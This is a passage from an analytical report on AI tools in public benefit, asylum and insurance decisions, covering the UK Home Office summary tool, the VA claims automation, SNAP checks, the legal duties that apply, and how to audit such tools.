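|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Failed the first check | 9% | 22% |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for getting to know the case, or a low score for factual consistency |

Open Rights Group points out that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. The increase is too large to be due to chance if the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, but nobody outside the Home Office knows how they picked them. If they concentrated on summaries that looked doubtful, 22 per cent overstates the error rate. The grounds for failure also changed, so some summaries that failed in the pilot might pass the new test, and vice versa.

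In the new test, the specialists score each summary on five criteria. One of these, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. But as Illingworth notes, a low relevance score can't by itself make a summary fail. A specialist could still fail a summary with a serious omission by judging it "not useful". The failure rate therefore includes some omissions but doesn't show how many, and the Home Office hasn't published the separate relevance scores.

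Suppose a claimant mentions once, on page 38, that the police came to her brother's house looking for her. A summary could omit this, the best evidence that she is in danger, and still pass because it is consistent with the transcript and gives a good overview of the rest of her story.

Specialists probably checked more than the 0.3 per cent of summaries that Open Rights Group reports for April to July. Illingworth says that the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. He reaches about the same percentage by assuming one summary for each of the 17,515 cases that the Home Office handles in an average month, or about 70,000 over four months. The true number is probably much lower, because the tool went live only at the end of April and the whole queue of people awaiting a first decision was about 58,500 in October 2025.

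The share of summaries checked matters more for protecting claimants than for estimating the error rate. A random sample of 203 would be enough to show that roughly one summary in five is faulty, but nearly all the faulty ones would remain in use. Specialists removed the bad summaries in the pilot before any official saw them, whereas officials have to find most of them themselves in live use.

Norris says that officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. If officials do read everything, that should protect claimants from a bad summary. But Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* says that officials don't have to check the summary against its source. By August 2026, officials had sent seven reports of problems to the feedback inbox in four months. If one summary in five is faulty, officials either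 aren't noticing the faults or aren't reporting them.

Illingworth argues that the tool can save reading time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is mostly right, though an official who conducted the interview might need only a reminder before rereading it, and the Home Office says it designed the tool partly to provide such reminders. The pilot can't show whether Illingworth is right because it recorded how long officials took, not which pages they read.

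Claimants can correct the record of their interview but can't see the summary, so the people best placed to notice a missing fact can't point it out. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, wrote in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell claimants about the use of AI.

The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to navigate interview records and policy information. A spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department says it monitors the tools regularly and will publish updated evaluations.

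For now, outsiders can check little of this. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a ruling by the UK's information regulator, allowed the department to withhold further material about the pilot evaluation. The Home Office has also refused to publish the instructions it gives the model. EIN, an immigration law network, reports that lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group argue the tools may be unlawful. Nobody has published evidence on whether the tool has changed who receives asylum.

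### How good were asylum decisions before the tool?

A faulty summary might do little extra harm if officials working without one already missed the same facts. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) provides a baseline for that comparison. John Tuckett is the independent inspector of the UK's borders and immigration system, and his team gathered its evidence between June and December 2025, before the summary tool was fully rolled out.

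The Home Office wants at least 75 per cent of decisions to meet its quality standard. Inspectors calculated that 54 per cent did in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62 per cent, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

Most of the substandard decisions probably still had the right outcome. In the routine samples, reviewers rated 40 per cent of decisions "unsatisfactory but outcome correct" and 6 per cent "unsatisfactory and wrong". The 6 per cent includes serious failures over safeguarding, security and modern slavery as well as wrong outcomes.

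In August and September 2025, a Home Office team did a separate check with a much worse result. It sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough supporting evidence. The inspectors considered those 37 "likely to be incorrect", but a claimant may well be a refugee even if the official recorded too little evidence to show it. The sample was also small and covered only grants, so it can't replace the 6 per cent as an estimate for all decisions.

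These problems also weaken the pilot's finding on decision quality. The pilot's reviewers recorded their assessments in Calibre, the quality system whose figures the inspectors later couldn't reconcile. If the reviewers applied its standards inconsistently, a real effect of the tool would have been even harder to detect.

Some problems arise during the interview, and even an accurate summary can't include facts that the interview missed. Managers wanted officials to finish most interviews within two hours, and more than three-quarters of the officials surveyed said this was too short for a thorough one. Inspectors found cases in which officials asked claimants to limit their answers or failed to explore important facts.

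Officials also had strong reasons to save time. In the inspectors' survey, 84 per cent said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Annual turnover was 42 per cent, and people typically left after about 11 months. An inexperienced official who is behind on her targets may rely on a summary more heavily than the volunteers in an eight-week pilot did.

Staff also use AI other than the official tools. The inspectors found that officials had inappropriately used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in asylum interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either. Managers said they had dealt with these cases, but the inspectors did not report how many there were. In the survey, 38 of 252 officials said they had used AI other than the two approved asylum tools in interviews or decisions. Some of that use may have been harmless,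 such as correcting grammar.

The other approved tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. It had reached every unit by July 2025, and the inspectors found its effectiveness and reliability "varied". About half of the surveyed officials who had used AI tools agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15 per cent disagreed. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that the policy notes are already summaries, so summarising them again can lose more detail.

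### Veterans' claims in the United States

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation for injuries and illnesses connected with military service. Since December 2021 it has used a tool called Automated Decision Support on claims for certain medical conditions. KSL, a broadcaster in Utah, published an investigation of the tool by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University.

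The tool collects a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data points, and writes a summary. If it finds too little evidence for a decision, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise, the claim goes to an official called a rater, who uses the summary to judge whether military service caused the condition and how severe it is. Keyword scanning is older than language models, but it can miss evidence in much the same way.

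The tool's decision about whether a file is complete may matter more than its summary. By law, the VA must help veterans gather the evidence for their claims. Suppose a veteran with asthma has a note from an army clinic about breathing trouble, and the tool misses it. The tool may then send the claim to a rater without ordering an examination, and the rater may deny the claim for lack of evidence. The VA would call this a "duty-to-assist" error, just as it would if a human clerk had overlooked the note.

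By April 2026, the tool was handling 50,000 claims a month, about twice its 2023 average. The VA plans to use it on 90 per cent of all claims by the end of 2027.

Duty-to-assist errors rose from more than 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to more than 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. One of The Beam's sources, a lawyer, says the tool is undoubtedly a contributing cause. Quinn Slaven, the VA's press secretary, says there is "no evidence" that the tool causes errors. He attributes the rise to appeals, because veterans sent four times as many refusals for higher-level review in 2026 as in 2020.

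Slaven's explanation accounts for much of the increase. The VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more appeals reveal more errors even if the quality of decisions stays the same. If errors had grown in line with reviews, they would have risen from 66,000 to 264,000. On that rough calculation, the extra reviews explain about 198,000 of the 263,000 additional errors, or three-quarters. The comparisons for errors and reviews start a year apart, so the true share could be quite different.

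Reviewers sent back 23 per cent of the VA decisions they reviewed in 2021 and 35 per cent in 2026. The number of reviews can't directly explain this increase, and Slaven did not respond to The Beam's questions about the increase. Perhaps the original decisions got worse, but veterans with strong cases may also have become more likely to appeal, especially if more of them had lawyers.

The PACT Act, which Congress passed in August 2022, is another possible cause. It expanded benefits for veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic hazards, which brought in new claims. In many of these cases it also requires the VA to obtain a medical examination or opinion. Failing to do so became a new kind of duty-to-assist error, which the department could make with or without the tool. The law took effect less than a year after the tool arrived, so annual totals can't separate their effects.

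The VA's own quality checks seem inconsistent with the appeal figures. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA official, told Congress in April 2026 that errors were falling and accuracy was the highest in two years. The accuracy rate was close to 94 per cent, below the department's target of 96. The VA calculates it from a sample of both approvals and refusals, scoring each medical condition in a claim separately.

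Both sets of figures could be right, because Devlin's figure covers all decisions and the appeal figure covers only those that people challenged. For example, if the VA decides 10,000 conditions and gets 600 wrong, its accuracy is 94 per cent. If veterans then ask for a review of 500 refusals, and 175 of those are among the 600 errors, reviewers will send back 35 per cent. A two-year high, however, doesn't show whether accuracy is better or worse than in 2021, before the tool existed.

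Individual cases show that the tool can miss evidence. The Beam describes a 2024 case in which the VA had proposed to cut a veteran's compensation for hearing loss. A review found that an automated system had missed relevant evidence in his records. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service treatment records of a veteran with asthma. The VA had refused his claim without an examination, and the board sent it back.

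Staff at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. But two appeals and some staff complaints can't show how often it fails, or whether people working without it would fail less often.

The VA could use its own records to find out whether the tool causes errors. It introduced the tool at different times in different offices and for different conditions, so it could compare error rates before and after each introduction with rates where the tool was not yet in use. The comparison should use a random sample of claims, including those that nobody appealed. Without this comparison, the VA has no good basis for ruling out the tool as a cause, and its critics cannot reliably estimate how many errors the tool causes.

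### Checking food assistance before payment

American states have begun to use AI to find mistakes in SNAP cases before paying benefits. Michigan officials call this check a "case read". In March 2026, David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a Senate subcommittee that an AI tool had helped the department do 17,500 case reads in three months. He said the tool had caught more than $150,000 of potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*.

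That works out at about $100 per case. The 1,500 may be the cases the tool flagged, or just a batch whose results someone had added up. If the tool flagged them, it found a possible problem in about one case in 12. The testimony leaves out how many of these problems proved real and whether the households would have received too much or too little.

The department also needs to know how many errors the tool misses. The state could estimate this by having a supervisor reread a random sample of the cases the tool had cleared. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for records that might show whether the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English. It also wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval before using the tool.

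The ACLU has reason to ask, because a different Michigan agency ran an automated fraud system that falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants. The state finalised a $20 million settlement over it in 2024. Unlike that system's checks, the case reads take place before payment, so they shouldn't lead to demands that people repay money they have already spent. But a false alarm can still delay a family's food money, and nobody has published figures on such delays.

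Other governments are using or considering AI at different points in the process:

| Place | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| New York City | Flags mismatched calculations before staff process a case |
| Maryland | Exploring tools to help verify work for food assistance and Medicaid |
| Florida | Lawmakers have made provision for a system to check SNAP eligibility |

New York developed its tool with the consulting firm McKinsey and plans to bring the work in-house, according to Stratman's *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*. The Center Square's *Maryland looks to AI as SNAP rules tighten* reports that Maryland's project is one of several sharing $2.6 million in grants. The Florida example comes from Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), which also reports advocates' warnings that there is little evidence of safeguards. Marketplace describes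 the systems states are buying as untested.

A caseworker can easily confirm a mismatch in a calculation by redoing the sum. Work verification is harder when the evidence is an employer's letter or irregular payslips. A pilot described by GovExec (2026) leaves more to the caseworker. The tool answers her questions about SNAP policy, cites its sources and suggests next steps, but it doesn't decide whether the household is eligible. The SNAP experiment showed that wrong answers to policy questions can still mislead caseworkers.

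States have a financial reason to act quickly. Until now, the federal government has usually paid for all SNAP benefits, but a federal law of July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, will make states with high payment error rates pay part of the cost. From fiscal year 2028, a state will pay 5 per cent of the cost of benefits if its error rate is at least 6 per cent, rising to 10 per cent if the rate is at least 8 per cent and 15 per cent if it is at least 10 per cent.

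Michigan's rate was nearly 10 per cent in the year before Knezek's testimony. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would save $50 million if its rate fell from 10 to 9.9 per cent. Even an expensive tool could pay for itself by correcting a few errors, if the corrections brought the state's rate below one of these thresholds.

But the payment error rate leaves out households that the state wrongly refuses. Suppose an AI tool flags an application because a payslip is missing, and the caseworker refuses the family when they can't produce it in time. If the family was eligible, the refusal is a mistake, but it doesn't raise the error rate that determines the penalty. Such refusals may even lower the rate if they fall mostly on families with complicated incomes, whose payments are hardest to calculate. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, from CBPP, a think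 tank that opposes the penalties, makes the related point that a programme can be "accurate" while failing to reach people in need.

A state could guard against this by tracking wrongful refusals alongside payment errors, starting from the federal reviews that produced the 17 per cent figure. If the payment error rate fell after the state introduced a tool but wrongful refusals rose, the tool would be saving money at the expense of eligible families.

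### Contracts and health insurance

The US government has also used a language model to decide which contracts to review for cancellation. In June 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a tool that an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency had written for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could supposedly do without them.

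The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters (a few pages) of each contract, so nothing after that could affect the result. The model also misread some contracts' values, putting more than a thousand at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, but this doesn't establish that the tool's output caused the cancellations.

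The best-known dispute in health insurance concerns software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using a tool called nH Predict to cut off older patients' care too early. The complaint alleges that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against these refusals. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a judge allowed claims for breach of contract to go ahead but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

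Lawyers and journalists have often cited the 90 per cent reversal rate on appeal to claim that the tool is wrong 90 per cent of the time. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so the overall error rate could be far below 90 per cent. But 18 would still seriously undercount the wrong refusals if many of the other patients were too ill to appeal.

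In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot in six states in which private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay. A clinician must approve any refusal. The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves on treatment it considers unnecessary.

This creates an incentive similar to that of the SNAP penalties, because a company can earn more when it refuses more. Medicare adjusts the payments based on measures of quality, such as how quickly the companies respond. To find out whether the savings come from refusing unnecessary treatment, Medicare would also have to review a sample of refusals that nobody appealed and count how many patients should have received the care.

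## What does the law require?

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a person who can overrule the software, the same safeguard as in Medicare's pilot. They may also require an agency to tell applicants about the system, give reasons for decisions, let people correct mistakes, test the system before using it and keep records afterwards. But legislators mostly had scores and automatic decisions in mind, so a tool that only summarises the evidence may fall outside the strictest rules.

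| Law or guidance | Whom it binds | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Most organisations that handle personal data | Applies since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of the systems it lists | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, rules on automated decisions | Most organisations that handle personal data | In force since February 2026 |
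| White House memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Issued April 2025 |
| California SB 1120 | Health insurers and health plans | In force since January 2025 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Health insurers | In force since July 2026 |

### Which systems does the AI Act cover?

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems, and an annex lists the uses that count as high-risk. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to judge whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Other entries cover credit scoring, the examination of asylum applications, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

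According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a system that ranks applications for social housing by urgency is high-risk, and so is one that recommends whether to pay someone unemployment benefit, even if a case handler makes the decision. If the housing office were in the EU and its module scored applicants, the Act would clearly apply.

Other allocations fall outside the list. A private charity that gives away its own money is outside because it is not a public authority. So is software that checks whether a health insurance claim is valid, because the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing. A European insurer could therefore face high-risk duties for a tool that sets patients' premiums but not for one that helps refuse their claims. The Commission accepts that claim-checking software might affect whether people can benefit from their cover.

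The duties were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed them. Its recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on suppliers' quality management, was ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers update.

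Systems in service before December 2027 have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) calls the legal position of public authorities unclear. The Act's original text gave them until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an agency that buys a module now may have several years before these duties apply.

### A person with real authority

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies in the EU, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises all require safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

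Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an agency can't avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the software proposes. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The *SCHUFA* case extended Article 22 to software that produces only a score. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan because of a poor score.

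In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have no protection, because the agency would owe them no explanation for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. If housing officials nearly always refused households below the module's cut-off, the same reasoning would suggest that producing the module's score was the decision, even if officials signed the letters. The court did not define "strongly".

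The 2025 Act replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone). The Act permits most solely automated decisions if people can learn about them, comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, which is common in disability and asylum files. Ministers can add detail by regulation, but the Act doesn't specify how much of a file an official must read.

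The AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. From December 2027, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that reviewers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Agencies must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The duty for other AI tools is much lighter. Since the Omnibus, organisations must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

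In US unemployment insurance and SNAP, federal law reserves eligibility decisions for "merit staff", civil servants whom states hire for their qualifications and not their political connections. Ho and colleagues trace the rule to the New Deal of the 1930s. They also describe conflicting regulations that require merit staff to make the decisions but require states to outsource the technology. An agency with a backlog may therefore have to choose between paying people late and using software that might break the staffing rules. States traditionally leave advice on particular claims to civil servants, but chatbots blur the line between that advice and general guidance.

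Some states have similar rules for health insurance. In California, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. In Arizona, a medical director must personally review each refusal on these grounds, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

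These laws require more of the reviewer than the merit-staffing rules, which mainly determine who makes the decision. But they don't cover refusals for other reasons, such as missing paperwork, and state insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. A California physician may still use an AI summary as a guide to the patient's history.

### Notice and reasons

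An applicant can't challenge the use of an AI system she doesn't know about. The AI Act will require agencies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. The GDPR already requires organisations to disclose decisions that fall under Article 22, and the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them.

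None of these rules clearly covers the Home Office's asylum tools, because the UK is outside the EU and officials formally make the decisions. In March 2026, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote a legal opinion for the campaign group Open Rights Group, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. It relies instead on procedural fairness, the older principle that public bodies must treat people fairly when deciding their cases. The barristers argue that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the failure to tell claimants "likely to be unlawful".

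This is one of the firmest conclusions in an opinion that mostly warns of risks. But a critic of the tools commissioned the lawyers who wrote it, and no court has yet accepted their argument. The Home Office's position is that caseworkers make the decisions and must read all the evidence. That would answer a complaint that the software decides cases, but not one that claimants have no chance to correct the software's mistakes.

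In the United States, agencies must notify people of a decision and the reasons for it, which is different from telling them about the software. The White House's 2024 guidance required federal agencies to notify people whom certain AI systems had disadvantaged. The 2025 memorandum that replaced it, M-25-21, does not include this notice in its minimum practices.

The law on giving reasons is older and more settled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments. The person who decides must then give reasons and identify the evidence behind the decision. An official who copied a fabricated statement from an AI summary could not identify any evidence for it.

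In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what someone can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a plain explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The organisation could, for example, explain how different data would have changed the result.

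A language model's written reasons are a poor basis for such an explanation. The housing office could instead run the module several times with the physiotherapist's letter and several times without it, to allow for random variation, and see whether the score changes.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output that significantly affect a person, if that person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 probably does not apply yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed. Lawyers could argue that it does, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

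### A chance to correct the record

*Goldberg* also gave welfare recipients the right to speak to the person deciding their case. The court thought written submissions were unrealistic for most of them, because many lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help. The woman who could only write that stairs were "very hard" would have the same problem with any system that assesses her from her letter.

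Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court held that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding a hearing. One reason was that these decisions usually depend on medical reports, which the court considered standard and unbiased. That assumption looks weaker now that some doctors use AI scribes. Another reason was that the agency sent recipients its provisional conclusion and a summary of the evidence it thought most relevant, so they could challenge mistakes before losing any money. Asylum claimants in the UK get no chance to check the AI summary.

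Data protection law may offer another route, whether or not a system counts as high-risk. Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate personal data and complete incomplete data, and the UK has kept this right. A summary of someone's medical letters is personal data about her. If it left out the physiotherapist's letter, she could ask the office to add a statement about the stairs. The office could reply that the letter is still in her file, but an official who reads only the summary won't see it.

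The right is little help to her if she learns about the summary too late. An organisation normally has a month to answer such a request, or up to three months in complicated cases. By then, the office may have given all 300 places to other households. Showing each applicant the summary before the decision would work better. The barristers argue that the Home Office breaches data protection law if its tool produces inaccurate summaries, or if the department fails to explain the tool to claimants or denies them access to the output.

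### Testing before use, records afterwards

*Mathews* is also the source of the test that US courts use to decide how much procedure a person is owed. They weigh three things:

- how much the benefit matters to the person
- the risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

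Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't assess the second of these without measuring how often its system is wrong. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process, probably conflicts with procurement law, and is probably "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts can overturn an agency's action. They also think the evaluation should compare the module with the people it assists.

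This is a sensible reading of *Mathews*, but courts have not adopted it as a general rule. The closest case may be a 2016 decision in which a federal court in Idaho found that a formula for setting disability-care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process. The argument also works best for people who already receive a benefit. The Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, and someone competing for a scarce housing place or grant may have no legal entitlement to it.

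Memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, so it covers the VA's claims tool but not Michigan's checks on food assistance.

UK law has no comparable list, but public bodies must make reasonable enquiries before they act, which is known as the *Tameside* duty. The barristers argue that this duty is especially strong for the asylum tools. They say the Home Office must investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of bias and whether something other than AI would save as much time. The 2024 pilot covered accuracy and the effect on decisions, but it was too small to show much about that effect.

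Public bodies must also consider how their policies affect different groups. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Nobody had to prove that the software was biased, which makes *Bridges* a useful precedent against an untested module. The barristers note that the Home Office has not published an equality assessment for the asylum tools.

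The AI Act requires suppliers to test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. Before a public body first uses the system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, and set out what it will do if harm occurs. Since the Omnibus, it can reuse parts of any data protection assessment it has already written.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to check for bias. Agencies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission also covers systems outside the high-risk list, but it doesn't require agencies to check those systems for bias.

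Once a high-risk system is in use, the agency must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short if an applicant appeals late. The Act also doesn't explicitly require an allocation system's logs to include the summary the official saw. Without that summary, a reviewer could confirm that the module ran but couldn't tell what it left out.

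### Tools that only prepare the evidence

Many of these duties depend on whether the software makes the decision or strongly influences it. Software that only produces summaries may formally do neither. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a supplier can exempt a system from the high-risk duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task". The supplier makes this assessment itself and must document it.

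The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats several kinds of summary as exempt. A summary of medical reports for someone deciding on healthcare benefits is exempt if that person must review the relevant information in the reports. A summary of a conversation is exempt if the case handler took part in the conversation and can check the summary. Neutral summaries of asylum interviews are also exempt, so the Home Office's tool would probably be exempt if the UK were in the EU.

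The draft seems inconsistent about this. Software that labels evidence as "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify for the procedural-task exemption, because the label is a value judgement that could affect the decision. Software that files documents into folders can be exempt only if it doesn't rank or omit any of them. But a summary that reduces 60 pages to one has to judge what matters and omit most of the evidence.

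The examples also treat added facts more strictly than missing ones. An asylum summary loses its exemption if it introduces something the claimant didn't say, but the draft doesn't mention leaving out something she did say. Someone could argue that a summary without the best evidence isn't "neutral", but the Commission hasn't explicitly warned about omissions, even though officials can look up added facts and are least likely to find missing ones.

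The Act exempts the medical summary because an official will check the reports, but the exemption also removes the duties to train and equip her to check them properly. The supplier no longer has to design the tool to guard against automation bias, and the agency no longer has to keep logs.

The Commission's draft limits the exemption. If a summary feeds into a score or recommendation, the combined system counts as high-risk, even if the summary tool would be exempt by itself. Adding a human reviewer isn't enough to exempt a system, and a system that profiles people can never be exempt. Recording that someone says she cannot climb stairs is probably not profiling, but rating the severity of her medical need probably is. The final examples may differ from those in the draft. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026.

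The reasoning in *SCHUFA* might apply to some summaries. If housing officials read only the summary and refuse almost everyone whose summary mentions no medical need, the summary determines the outcome about as firmly as a poor credit score would. But a summary is usually more open to interpretation than a score, so two officials can read the same one and reach different conclusions. The court was also concerned that an outside agency held information the lender lacked, whereas an office that runs its own module can explain it to applicants.

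An ordinary summary that officials read alongside the file therefore probably falls outside Article 22. It could fall within Article 22 if officials read only the summary, because under the 2018 guidelines an official who hasn't considered all the relevant data may not count as meaningfully involved, even with full authority to approve the application.

The American rules leave a similar gap. M-25-21 applies when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so an agency can argue that a summary falls outside it because it is only an aid to reading. A civil servant's decision satisfies a merit-staffing rule even if software selected the evidence she saw.

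Older public law can still apply because it concerns the decision rather than the software. The barristers argue that an asylum decision may be unlawful if the official relied on a summary that omitted relevant evidence, or if an error in the summary led to a material mistake of fact. When a claimant is fleeing torture, Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the UK to examine the claim rigorously. The barristers doubt that an assessment based on unreliable summaries without proper safeguards would be rigorous enough.

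If officials read the whole transcript, as the Home Office requires, much of this argument no longer applies. The barristers found no clear guidance telling officials to do so, but the minister has since stated the requirement in Parliament. A claimant who suspects that an official skipped the transcript still has to prove it.

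## What must an audit measure?

Laws that require testing mostly leave agencies to decide what to count and how many cases to check. A thorough audit of the housing office's module would have six stages.

| Stage | What the office does | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Set the terms | Writes down the decision, the errors that matter and the cost of each | Which results would rule the module out |
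| Build a reference set | Asks officials to work out the right answers for a sample of old files | What a correct output would contain |
| Test before use | Runs the module on those files | How often the output is wrong |
| Run silently | Runs the module on new files but shows nobody the output | Whether it works on current letters, scans and rules |
| Sample after launch | Draws files at random each month and rechecks them | How often decisions are wrong in real use |
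| Repeat after a change | Reruns the reference set when the model, instructions or rules change | Which cases now get a different result |

During the silent run, officials decide as usual, so an untested module can't harm anyone and the office can compare its output with decisions it hasn't influenced. But a silent run can't show how officials will react to the output, so the office needs a trial like Colorado's to find that out.

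### Errors that change the decision

Suppose an unemployment agency tests two modules on 1,000 old claims. If it followed module A, it would wrongly refuse 20 people and wrongly pay 60. If it followed module B, it would wrongly refuse 40 and wrongly pay 20. B leads to fewer mistakes, 60 against 80. But if the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as bad as a wrongful payment, A scores 3 × 20 + 60 = 120 and B scores 3 × 40 + 20 = 140, so A is the better choice. The agency should fix this weight before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick one that favours the module it already prefers.

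The agency also has to separate errors in the output from errors in the decision. Suppose reviewers check 400 of the housing module's summaries and find errors in 120. In 36 of these, the error is serious enough to lead to the wrong decision. Officials notice 12 of the 36 in time, and the other 24 lead to wrong decisions. The error rate is 30 per cent if the agency counts every summary with an error, 9 per cent if it counts only those with an error that serious, and 6 per cent if it counts only wrong decisions. Reviewers can identify the 36 by applying the policy first to the facts in the file and then to the facts in the summary, and comparing the results.

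The same reviewers should also check a sample of decisions that officials made without the module, because the 6 per cent means little without that comparison.

### Building the reference set

Past decisions are an imperfect answer key for an audit because they include officials' mistakes. Notes by trained professionals can also be incomplete. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians, from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys, against transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably leave some things out, but a module scored against such notes could be marked down for correct answers.

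The housing office should therefore build its key from the files themselves. Officials would read each file, list the decisive facts with their page numbers and apply the policy. The permitted answers must include "The file does not settle this", or the test can't detect gap-filling. The office should draw most of the files at random. It can add extra files with handwriting, translated letters or conflicting documents, but it should report those results separately because they would distort the overall rate. It should also withhold the test files from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the module to do well on them.

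Checkers need a written rule for which facts matter. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade the importance of medical details. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 without a written rule and 0.66 with one, but the second test used a different pair of models and more items, so the rule may not explain the whole improvement.

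### Read the file before the summary

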